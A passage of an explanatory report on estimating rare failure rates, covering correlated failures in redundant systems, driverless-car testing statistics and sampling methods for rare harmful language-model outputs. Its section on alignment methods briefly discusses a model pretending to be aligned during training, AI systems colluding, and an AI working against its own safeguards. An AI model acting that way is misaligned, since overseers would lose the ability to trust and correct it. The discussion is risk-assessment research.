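which has the same form as the beta-factor model. On their most favourable assumptions, a direct test of a perception system would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million. A correlation of just 0.01 brings it back up to 37 billion. They also calculated how much data it takes to prove that the correlation is low enough, and the answer is about as much as the direct test.

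That is a serious problem for the 2017 argument, because its saving in test data depends on a fact that takes the original amount of data to establish. Testers can look for joint failures in fog, glare and other hard conditions, where they are probably most common, but this covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include.

Gottschalk and colleagues also measured correlations between small neural networks that recognised handwritten letters. The errors of two networks trained on the same images had a correlation of 0.71. Using separate training images lowered it to 0.58, and using a different network design made hardly any difference. Training the networks to avoid each other's mistakes could push the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. When each network saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, a crude stand-in for different sensors,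 the correlation was about 0.25. At that level, using two subsystems reduces the test data needed by at most a factor of about ten. These networks were wrong on 10–30% of inputs, so their correlations may be a poor guide to those between a camera and a radar that each fail once in 100,000 hours. The results do support using different inputs over only training separate networks.

### What Mobileye said later

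Mobileye still multiplies failure probabilities for its perception system, which now has two subsystems, one with cameras only and the other with radar and lidar. The company's safety page states that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it. Mobileye calls this "true redundancy" and contrasts it with merging the sensor data first. The objection to merging, according to *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), is that sensors with overlapping views provide no independent backup if the system needs all of them to form its picture of the road.

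Mobileye's *True Redundancy* says that separate subsystems need tens of thousands of hours of validation data, while a merged system needs hundreds of millions. Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy* gives the figure for a merged system as millions of hours, so the claimed saving varies by a factor of about a hundred. The saving depends on the subsystems' errors being independent, a condition Mobileye includes in an investor presentation.

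The same presentation concedes that a majority vote works only for yes-or-no questions. Three subsystems may give three different positions for the edge of a lane. In Mobileye's solution, Primary-Guardian-Fallback, the guardian checks the primary subsystem's answer, and the car uses the fallback's answer if the check fails. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* (2025) reports that the company relies on this for rare, unpredictable errors, because a failure then requires at least two subsystems to go wrong. How much rarer this makes accidents depends on how often two subsystems fail together.

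Mobileye also no longer bases its case for safety on the failure rate alone. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) call a long average time between failures critical but "not sufficient", and add a requirement to eliminate unreasonable risks.

Other engineers have drawn a stricter conclusion from a similar design. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which can drive the car on its own in some conditions, switches to a safe fallback path if the car violates two or more safety limits, each calculated from a different sensor. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which compares this design with Mobileye's, concludes that each channel must keep its original integrity level even when others back it up. On that view, a backup adds protection but does not justify lower standards for the parts.

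### Four layers in a process plant

People can be backups too, and they share causes of failure with each other and with machines. Chemical engineers use layer of protection analysis, which assigns a failure probability to each safeguard between a disturbance and an accident and multiplies the probabilities. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) applies it to a vessel that separates gas from liquid and can explode if the pressure rises too far. The automatic controller fails with a probability of 10⁻², the operator's response to an alarm with 10⁻¹, the automatic safety system with 10⁻² and manual shutdown with 10⁻². The probability that a disturbance leads to an accident is therefore 10⁻⁷, or one in 10 million.

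Wen then built a Bayesian network, a diagram that links each event to the events that affect its probability. The network traces machine failures to causes such as lost power, and human errors to causes such as noise and fatigue. It gave an accident probability between 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, which is 76 to 1,100 times the product.

Wen also changed the inputs, so dependence explains only part of this gap. In the network, sensors have a failure probability of at least 10.5% and mental fatigue has an error probability of 20–30%, both far above the one in 100 that the first calculation used for most layers. Experts supplied the conditional probabilities.

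A cleaner comparison keeps the four original figures and changes only the dependence. Say that an operator who has missed the alarm also fails to shut the plant down by hand one time in ten, and that the safety system fails in one of every ten cases where the controller has failed, because the two share a power supply (both figures are invented). The accident probability is then

$$10^{-2} \times 10^{-1} \times 10^{-1} \times 10^{-1} = 10^{-5}$$

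which is a hundred times the original answer.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers often have one language model check another, or put a question to several and take the most common answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions to measure how much models' mistakes overlap. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would produce 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and design, which suggests that models may become less effective as backups for each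 other as they become more accurate.

These percentages are not a β, because they leave out the questions that only one model got wrong. It is more dangerous for the models to fail on the same questions than to choose the same wrong answer when both fail. If two models are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1%. They then give the same wrong answer on 0.6% of questions if their agreement rate is 60%, compared with 0.33% if it is 33%. If the second model is instead wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, a 60% agreement rate means they give the same wrong answer on 3%.

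Language models do seem to fail together. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed on 160 questions out of more than 12,000. If their failures were independent, the chance of finding even one such question would be 2%, even if every model had been wrong 70% of the time. The pattern matches Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which some inputs are hard for every version of a program. Part of the overlap is an artefact, because some of the questions on which the models agreed were flawed.

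*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a newer test, found a similar result. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right on about 98%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes alone could not be used to identify which one.

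Shared mistakes also distort measured error rates. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, which inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader. If a developer measures a chatbot's error rate this way and then uses the same grader as a filter, the measured rate is too low and the filter lets through the errors that the measurement missed. Exam questions offer only a few wrong answers, so the agreement rates may be different for free-form medical advice.

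### Alignment methods with shared failure modes

AI companies often describe their safety plans as defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection that are each supposed to work if the others fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that the protection this provides depends heavily on how much the layers' failures overlap. If ten alignment methods (techniques for making an AI system behave as its developers intend) each fail with a probability of 0.1, the probability that all ten fail is 10⁻¹⁰ if their failures are independent and 0.1 if they always fail together.

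Even a partial overlap can greatly raise the probability that all the methods fail together. Suppose a condition holds with a probability of 5%, and each of ten methods fails independently nine times out of ten under it. The methods fail less often the rest of the time, so each still has an overall failure probability of 0.1. All ten then fail together with a probability of about 0.05 × 0.9¹⁰, or 1.7%.

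Dung and Mai assessed seven methods against seven such conditions, which they call failure modes. Three of the methods are similar. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. A second method replaces the people with an AI system, and a third has a weaker model supervise the training of a stronger one. The first is vulnerable to five of the seven failure modes, and the other two to the same five plus collusion between AI systems. The shared five include sudden jumps in capability, a model that pretends to be aligned during training, and tasks on which judging an answer is as hard as producing one.

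Some methods, such as debate and representation engineering, complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which Dung and Mai think could expose a model that is pretending. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, so it does not depend on anyone's ability to judge answers. The only one of the seven failure modes that clearly affects both methods is that a model may carry its training over to new situations in dangerous ways. However, nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general system.

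Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They judged each combination by argument rather than experiment. In their table, they marked iterated amplification (which builds up a model's abilities from small tasks that humans set) as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they wrote that it may be prone to both. A shared failure mode also doesn't provide a value for β, because a mark in the table doesn't show how likely the condition is or how often each method fails under it. The analysis is more useful for choosing which methods to combine than for calculating a probability.

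### Adversaries

When the magazine Foom wrote about this work, a commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that measuring whether failures are correlated is pointless if an intelligent adversary can make normally unrelated failures happen at the same time. The article's author accepted this criticism as valid. It applies to every calculation in this section.

The objection is right about the multiplication, because an opponent chooses the situation. For harm that nobody intends, there is such an opponent only if the AI system itself works against its safeguards. Dung and Mai include two forms of this, deception and collusion, among their failure modes. They also note that users can still get past the safeguards of language models, despite great effort by developers.

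But the choice of layers can still matter against an opponent. If one weakness defeats every layer, the opponent has to find only that one, whereas layers with different weaknesses force it to find several and exploit them together. That may lower the chance of success, although no component failure rate shows by how much. An analyst can keep the two cases apart:

$$P(\text{all fail}) = P(\text{adversary}) \times P(\text{all fail} \mid \text{adversary}) + P(\text{none}) \times P(\text{all fail} \mid \text{none})$$

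If the layers fail together by accident once in a million demands, but there is a 1% chance that the system is working against them and a 50% chance that it then succeeds, the total probability of joint failure is about 0.5%. Almost all of that comes from the possibility that the system is working against the layers, and the 1% and 50% are both judgements.

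## What failure-free testing and operation can show

Testing a whole system avoids the problem of dependent parts, because a joint failure shows up in the results whatever caused it. However, this approach requires many tests.

The chance that $n$ independent trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$, and the 95% upper bound on the failure probability $p$ is the value at which such a clean run has only a 5% chance:

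$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The first approximation holds for small $p$, and the second rounds 2.996 to 3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. To show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice less than once in 10,000 interactions, a developer needs about 30,000 interactions without a failure. To show that it does so less than once in 10 million, the developer needs about 30 million. One failure during the test raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3.

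The 95% means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of a run without failures, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). It is not the probability that the system meets its target.

A system whose failure probability is exactly the target $p$ will usually fail a test that requires $3/p$ trials without a failure. It averages three failures over that many trials, so it passes only one time in 20. A system ten times safer than the target passes 74% of the time. In practice, a developer needs a system much safer than the claim to have a good chance of passing.

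The rule also assumes that the trials match the operational profile, that the system stays the same throughout, and that the testers notice every failure. If they miss half the failures, which is plausible for a chatbot whose wrong answers look right, the bound doubles to $6/n$.

### Targets beyond the reach of testing

In 1993 two papers, one by Ricky Butler and George Finelli and the other by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, argued that no feasible test could establish the reliability expected of airliner software. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) restates the argument. Aviation's limit is 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. To justify confidence that software meets this limit before an aircraft enters service, a manufacturer would have to either demonstrate that the software has no faults, which nobody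 could do convincingly for a complex program, or fly for long enough without a catastrophic failure. By the rule of three, that would take three billion hours, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. Software could therefore be far worse than the limit and still pass any feasible test.

For design faults, including those in software, Western aviation regulators responded by accepting evidence that the developers followed approved practices instead of asking for a failure probability. The 10⁻⁹ limit has therefore not been demonstrated statistically for software. Britain's nuclear regulator requires both evidence of good development and independent checks that include statistical testing. Bishop and colleagues consider this more realistic, but they note that the regulator usually applies it to systems with less extreme targets, each one of several layers of protection.

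Good development practice can still produce very unreliable systems. Bishop and colleagues mention that the early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of not starting properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in 2016. They used the 2013 US traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

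Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much more driving. RAND estimates that it would take about five billion miles to show a death rate 20% lower. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the better cars about 43, and a smaller gap could easily be due to chance.

Adding a safety monitor, a separate device that watches for danger and stops the car, does not reduce the number of failure-free miles needed. Bishop and colleagues point out that a monitor's effectiveness depends on which mistakes that car makes, so nobody can measure the monitor separately and multiply its failure probability by the car's.

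### Counting what the assessor already believes

Before a car goes on the road, its manufacturer already has some evidence of how reliable it is from simulations, code checks and experience with similar designs. Bayesian inference can take this evidence into account, but the textbook version needs a complete prior distribution, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Assessors seldom have grounds for that much detail, so they tend to choose a curve that looks plausible or makes the mathematics easy. When failures are rare, that choice can determine the result.

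Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only three numbers from the assessor: an engineering goal $\varepsilon$ for the failure rate, the prior confidence $\theta$ that the car meets this goal, and a lower bound on any car's failure rate. Infinitely many prior distributions fit these numbers. The assessor uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim about the failure rate after the test results are included, so that no unstated assumption can make the car look safer.

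Suppose the claim is that the death rate is no higher than $p$, and the test produced no deaths. The least favourable prior then puts probability $\theta$ exactly at the goal and the rest just above $p$. Cars much worse than $p$ would probably have killed someone during the test, so a clean record soon rules them out. A car just above $p$ is the hardest to rule out. The odds that the claim is true after $n$ clean miles are

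$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\, e^{(p-\varepsilon)n}$$

In Zhao and colleagues' example, the goal is a death rate 100 times lower than human drivers', but the claim to be shown is only that the car is as safe as they are. With $\theta$ at 90%, the odds start at 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, so the failure-free miles only have to roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million. If $\theta$ is 10%, the car needs 476 million.

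The required mileage is lower because of the prior. With $\theta$ at 50%, the formula gives 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's figure, and at 95% it gives zero. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver has a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, so that record is weak evidence on its own.

The method therefore helps only if the assessor can defend the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking how many earlier systems that passed similar checks turned out to have no safety faults. They think high confidence is possible if simple conventional software, which engineers can verify, backs up the learned parts. *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) cites contrary evidence, including object recognition that succeeds only about 80% of the time and safety monitors that are far from perfect.

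No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about performance better than the goal. The method also becomes very demanding after a death. With one death, it requires 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of about four deaths per billion miles, compared with about one billion miles under two standard priors.

Much of that gap comes from the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in 10¹⁵ miles to allow for accidents such as a burst tyre. After a death, the least favourable prior places the good cars at the floor, where a death is almost impossible, and it takes a great many miles without another death to offset this. Raising the floor to one in 10¹² lowers the requirement to 2.2 billion miles. Few people could say which floor is right, and the choice would have made no difference if there had been no deaths.

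### Claiming safety for the next period only

Bishop and colleagues propose a claim about the probability of an accident in the next year, which is weaker than a claim about the lifetime accident rate and easier to support. It is enough for an operator who must decide whether to run a fleet for another year. Each year without an accident then helps to justify running the fleet for the next, a process they call "bootstrapping".

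In the simplest form of the method, the assessor states only the prior probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. If it has one, the worst case is a fault that occurs rarely enough to have stayed hidden so far but often enough to appear soon. If the prior probability is 90% and there have been no accidents, the chance of an accident is at most 6% over a future period with up to five times as much operation as the past. The table gives the prior probability needed for 95% confidence in a future without accidents.

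| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior probability of no dangerous fault |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

The last row illustrates Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 point that confidence about a future period much longer than the one already observed has to come almost entirely from what the assessor believed beforehand. The top rows are most useful to a cautious operator, because there even an assessor with doubts can justify a short period of use.

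The past and future in the table are amounts of operation, so a growing fleet completes the future amount sooner than a fleet of constant size. If vehicles join at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time. Completing five times the past operation then takes only $\sqrt{6} - 1$, or about 1.45, times as long as the past did.

In one of the paper's examples, five vehicles run for two years without an accident. This record allows another 600 vehicle-months of operation, which would last ten years at that fleet size. If the operator adds ten vehicles a month, the allowance lasts about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the allowance above 15 months.

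McGregor and Hostetler's staged release of AI systems follows the same logic, and Bishop and colleagues show how to calculate how fast the scope can widen. In this model, repeated 5% risks cannot add up to a large one, because a system with a 92% chance of being free of faults has at most an 8% chance of ever causing an accident of this kind. The 8% limit depends on the 92% estimate being accurate.

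A prior that places substantial confidence in a complete absence of dangerous faults is most credible for simple vehicles in closed places, such as a truck in a mine or a metro train. Bishop and colleagues do not expect that much confidence for a car that can go anywhere. For such cars, they use the simple calculation only as an approximation in the first months, when the total distance driven is small.

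### What an update does to old evidence

All of these calculations assume that the car does not change during or after testing. But manufacturers change the software while they collect the miles, and a retrained network may fail in situations that the previous version handled well.

Zhao and colleagues deal with this by adding one more belief, the probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has covered 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show that it is as safe as human drivers. If the new version is certain to be no worse, the manufacturer needs no more miles. If the probability is 99%, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death, and if it is 80%, it needs about 170 million.

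The last figure is larger than the 69 million miles the manufacturer would need if it discarded the old record, because starting afresh requires 90% confidence that the new version meets the engineering goal. An 80% chance of being no worse than the old version is a weaker belief, so it takes more driving to make up for it. In this example, if the assessor puts the probability that the new version is as good at 10% or less, the old miles support no claim about it.

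A safety subsystem that catches most errors can support a manufacturer's argument that a small update barely matters, but only if the unchanged subsystem also catches the new version's errors. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes which failures the subsystem has to handle.

The same calculation applies when a company moves unchanged cars to a new city, because different weather and traffic can change the death rate as much as new software can.

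### When some miles are harder than others

Popov objects to using one failure rate for every mile. A manufacturer can collect a million failure-free miles on quiet motorways and learn little about failures on city streets in the rain. Because the formulas above treat all miles as alike, they can underestimate the failure rate even when the prior is conservative.

His alternative divides driving into operating conditions, such as types of road and weather, and gives each one two uncertain quantities: the share of miles driven in it and the accident rate there. The overall rate is

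$$P(\text{accident per mile}) = \sum_i P(\text{condition } i) \times P(\text{accident per mile} \mid \text{condition } i)$$

The miles driven in each condition update its estimated share of use, and the accidents in those miles, or their absence, update its estimated accident rate.

Driving without an accident can raise the estimated accident rate. In a hypothetical example from Popov, five cars drive 500 miles under five conditions without an accident. The assessor had expected 10% of driving to take place in the most dangerous condition, but the cars drove about a quarter of their miles there. Although the estimated rate falls in every condition, the most dangerous one now has a weight of 23%, so the expected overall rate rises from about 2.29 to 2.45 accidents per 1,000 miles. With a single rate for all conditions, the estimate would have fallen after the same 500 miles.

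The rise in the rate depends on treating the test miles as a sample of future use. If the manufacturer deliberately sent the cars to difficult roads, customers may still drive there only 10% of the time. With those original shares, the rate falls to about 1.95. The mix of miles does matter, but an assessor has to know why the cars drove where they did to judge whether that mix represents future use.

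Popov also assumes that an assessor can learn nothing about one condition from experience in another. This assumption is convenient but often false, since a fault that appears in rain may well exist in dry weather too.

Some people in a fleet can also face a high risk even when the fleet's average risk is low. In Popov's *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (2025), each car records its own mix of conditions and uses accident rates from the whole fleet. A car that operates mostly in heavy traffic then gets an above-average risk estimate, and the manufacturer can warn or stop that car alone. Popov looked for real data to test this method on and found that American, British and German accident databases lack the necessary detail.

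### Dividing the inputs of a learned component

The same weighted sum works inside a component that learned its behaviour from data. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide the possible inputs of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, into small cells. They then calculate

$$\lambda = \sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i\, \lambda_i$$

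where $\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the probability that an input in real use falls in cell $i$, $\lambda_i$ is the classifier's error rate within that cell, and $\lambda$ is its error rate in use.

A traffic-light classifier can serve as an example, with invented figures and three large groups of inputs in place of cells. The classifier operates in clear weather 90% of the time, with one error in a million inputs. It operates in rain 9.9% of the time, with one error in 100,000, and in low sun 0.1% of the time, with one error in 100. The overall error rate, weighted by how often each condition occurs, is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, and low sun contributes 84% of it. If the route changes and low sun becomes ten times as common, the analyst can recalculate the overall rate without new tests, which would not be possible from a single overall error rate.

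Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on points in a square, each with one of two labels that might stand for red and green traffic lights. They measure the smallest distance between two points with different labels and divide the square into 62,500 cells slightly narrower than that distance. They estimate from the data how likely an input is to land in each cell, then test the classifier on random points from every cell and count its errors. Finally, they combine the results, carrying the uncertainty of each estimate into the total.

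Dong and colleagues list several assumptions behind this method. One is that the data represent real use, but developers often collect training data with equal numbers from each category. If the traffic-light data contained clear weather, rain and low sun in equal shares, the calculated error rate would be about 280 times too high. If the data contained too little low sun, the calculated rate would be too low. The method also assumes that every input in a cell has the same correct label, that inputs are spread evenly within a cell, and that the estimates are independent.

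The assumption about empty cells is the most worrying for rare harm. Most cells contain no data, so nobody knows their correct labels. Dong and colleagues run the classifier on random points from each empty cell and take the most common label as correct, assuming the classifier does better than random guessing everywhere. If it mislabels a whole cell, the wrong label is taken as correct and the cell gets an error rate of zero. Such mistakes are most likely in unfamiliar situations, which are also where the cells are empty.

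Real images have too many cells to test them all, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues therefore compress the images into a few features, estimate the profile over those features and test only a sample of cells. In this version they also assume that the choice of sample is the main source of uncertainty.

If every tested cell is clean, Dong and colleagues' formula gives an error rate and variance of zero, and therefore an upper bound of zero. Yet by the rule of three, 1,000 clean cells chosen at random are compatible with errors in 0.3% of the rest. Dong and colleagues recommend special sampling methods for rare errors within a cell, a problem that also arises with language models, but those methods do not help with unsampled cells.

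### Driverless cars in 2026

Driverless taxis have covered enough miles to apply some of these calculations. Waymo (2026) publishes a running crash record, and the latest update covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas through June 2026.

Waymo compares its crashes on surface streets, regardless of who was at fault, with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the human figures come from police reports, with a 32% correction for unreported injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still exceed 70%.

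Waymo gives each reduction as a percentage and as a number of crashes avoided, which together imply the approximate crash counts. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals calculated from those counts.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 185 | about 1,026 | 82% | 79–84% |
| Pedestrian injured | about 7 | about 94 | 93% | 85–97% |
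| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The ranges are somewhat too narrow because they treat the human figures as exact. Even so, the record is now informative about injury crashes in general and about serious ones. There were only three serious crashes, but with six the reduction would still be about 90%.

Clubic reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271 million miles. A death-free record of that length would fall just short of the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but a single death would raise the upper bound on the death rate to 60% above the human rate. The national rate also includes country roads and motorways, so it may be the wrong comparison for city streets.

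The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, reports in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. Companies must report even slight contact to the government, so IIHS researchers read each report and kept only the crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Carrier Management (2026) counts 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The count of 64 implies a range of about 60% to 76% for the reduction.

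This agrees with Waymo's claim about the direction and rough size of the difference, although the IIHS used Waymo's mileage figures and its own judgement about which crashes to include. The IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not have to publish their mileage.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics doubt the comparison measures the quality of the driving software. They argue that the result may mainly reflect automatic emergency braking, because Waymo's new cars, full of expensive sensors, are compared with a human-driven fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. This objection matters a great deal for a comparison with attentive drivers in new cars, but hardly at all for whether replacing ordinary traffic with Waymo's cars reduces injuries.

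The average also combines places with different crash rates, as Popov's argument would suggest. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that, in the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% below in San Francisco and 4% above in Austin, where the sample was small. Serious crashes are even harder to compare by city. Waymo had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta by March 2026. Human drivers would have only about one serious crash over that distance at the rate in the table, so even a record of none there would be weak evidence that Waymo's rate is lower. By the rule of three, showing a lower rate would take about 14 million miles without a serious crash.

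Software updates similarly limit what the record can show about the current version. Waymo added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, or 17 million a month. If a new version ran across the whole fleet for a month without a serious crash, that would show with 95% confidence, without data from older versions, that its serious-crash rate was below the human rate. To show the same for deaths, the version would have to stay in service unchanged for more than 16 months without a death.

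## Estimating language model outputs too rare to sample

A test without failures puts an upper limit on the failure probability. Measuring the probability itself requires observing some failures, which takes far more samples.

Suppose a language model gives a harmful answer with probability $p$, and the tester draws $N$ independent answers and calculates the share that are harmful. That share has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the relative error, which for small $p$ is about

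$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

Estimating a failure rate $p$ by sampling with a relative error of 10% requires $N = 100/p$ answers, enough to see about 100 failures. That means a million answers if the model fails once in 10,000, and ten billion if it fails once in 100 million. Bounding the rate by the rule of three takes only $3/p$ answers with no failures, so measuring it this precisely takes about 33 times as many. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, estimates failure rates by repeated sampling and warns that answers from a live service may be correlated, which would make the calculated uncertainty too small.

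When failures are rare, a small sample can hide whether a safety measure works. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, to write code that compares secrets safely. The harm is unintended, since a programmer asks for ordinary code and occasionally gets a version whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand answers from either the original or the retrained model usually contained no failure, so they could not show that the training had helped. Settling the question took a few hundred thousand answers.

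### Random queries and random answers

Chance enters a chatbot's behaviour twice. Users send different queries, and the model normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so one query can get a safe answer 9,999 times and a harmful one once. The overall probability combines the two:

$$P(\text{harm per query}) = \sum_x P(x)\, p(x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability that a user sends query $x$, and $p(x)$ is the elicitation probability, the probability that $x$ produces the harmful behaviour. The formula is a weighted sum like the one for driving conditions, with queries in place of rain and motorways.

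Tests that draw one answer per query give little information about $p(x)$. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. Phi-4 looked about equally safe in the one-answer test, at 1.0%, but rose to 27.1% with 10,000 answers per request.

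Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied the other source of chance in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), and several later papers adopted their version of the problem. The model always outputs its most probable next token, so only the query is random, and the goal is to estimate how often a random query leads to one particular token. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), Wu and Hilton obtained the true values by running 2³², or 4.3 billion, random inputs through very small models with one, two or four layers. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ turns up only about four times in that many inputs, so even its "true" value has an error of around 50%.

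### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the rare answer common and then corrects for it. The tester draws answers from a second model, called the proposal, that gives harmful answers often. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how probable it was under the original model:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}\, h(y_i)$$

$P(y)$ is the probability that the original model produces answer $y$, $Q(y)$ is the probability that the proposal produces it, and $h(y)$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise.

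Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in a million times, and the proposal does so half the time because it makes every harmful answer 500,000 times more probable. Each harmful answer sampled from the proposal then gets a weight of 1/500,000. About 50 of every 100 sampled answers are harmful, so the estimate is (50 × 1/500,000) / 100, or one in a million. Its relative error is about 10%, and plain sampling would need 100 million answers to match that.

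Real proposals don't raise every harmful answer by the same factor. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two things that determine the error:

$$(\text{relative error})^2 = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

The first term depends on $r$, the share of the proposal's answers that are harmful. The second depends on $\chi^2$, which is zero if the proposal raises the probability of every harmful answer by the same factor and grows as those factors become more uneven. If the tester uses the original model as the proposal, $r$ equals $p$ and $\chi^2$ is zero, so the tester again needs $100/p$ samples.

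The estimate becomes unreliable when the proposal hardly ever produces some of the harmful answers that the original model gives, which Yang and colleagues call under-coverage. Suppose the harm takes two forms, which the original model produces with probabilities of 10⁻⁷ and 9 × 10⁻⁷. The proposal produces the first form half the time but the second only once in 100,000 answers. A batch of 1,000 answers then has a 99% chance of containing none of the second form, and the estimate is about 10⁻⁷, ten times too low, even though it is based on about 500 harmful answers. In the remaining 1% of batches, a single answer of the second form has a weight of 0.09 and raises the estimate to about 9 × 10⁻⁵, which is 90 times too high. Averaging the estimates from many batches would give the right probability, but a tester usually has only one batch.

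Inspecting the weights does not reveal the problem, because the answers that would reveal it are missing from the batch. Yang and colleagues also point out that an answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound quickly. If the original model is twice as likely as the proposal to choose each of 20 tokens, the weight is about a million.

Reichherzer and colleagues showed how large these errors can get by comparing importance sampling with direct counts on programming tasks where insecure code could take several forms. In three cases, their proposal produced few or none of the failures that the target model produced. The estimates in those cases were 77 times too low, 24 times too low and 11 times too high, although the direct counts rested on only 5 to 21 failures. Where the proposal reproduced at least 90% of the failures, the estimates were within 40%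 of the count. The researchers needed the direct counts to tell these cases apart, and a tester who has direct counts doesn't need importance sampling.

In Wu and Hilton's setting, where the query is random, the proposal has to search for queries that lead to the chosen token. According to Parulekar and Liu, it often finds none for the rarest tokens, so the estimate is exactly zero.

Still, importance sampling needs far fewer samples than direct counting when coverage is good. Angell and colleagues compared its estimates with direct counts from 10,000 answers per query and found that it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also needed fewer on twenty harmless but leading questions that could draw out flattery. The saving was larger there than on a similar set that could draw out invented facts, because flattery was rarer. Both sets of questions are closer to unintended harm than the 313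 harmful requests are.

The comparison provides little evidence about probabilities below about 10⁻⁴, at which 10,000 answers contain one failure on average. One of the estimates is 5 × 10⁻¹², and confirming it to within 10% would take 20 trillion answers. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so an outside tester can't apply it to most commercial chatbots.

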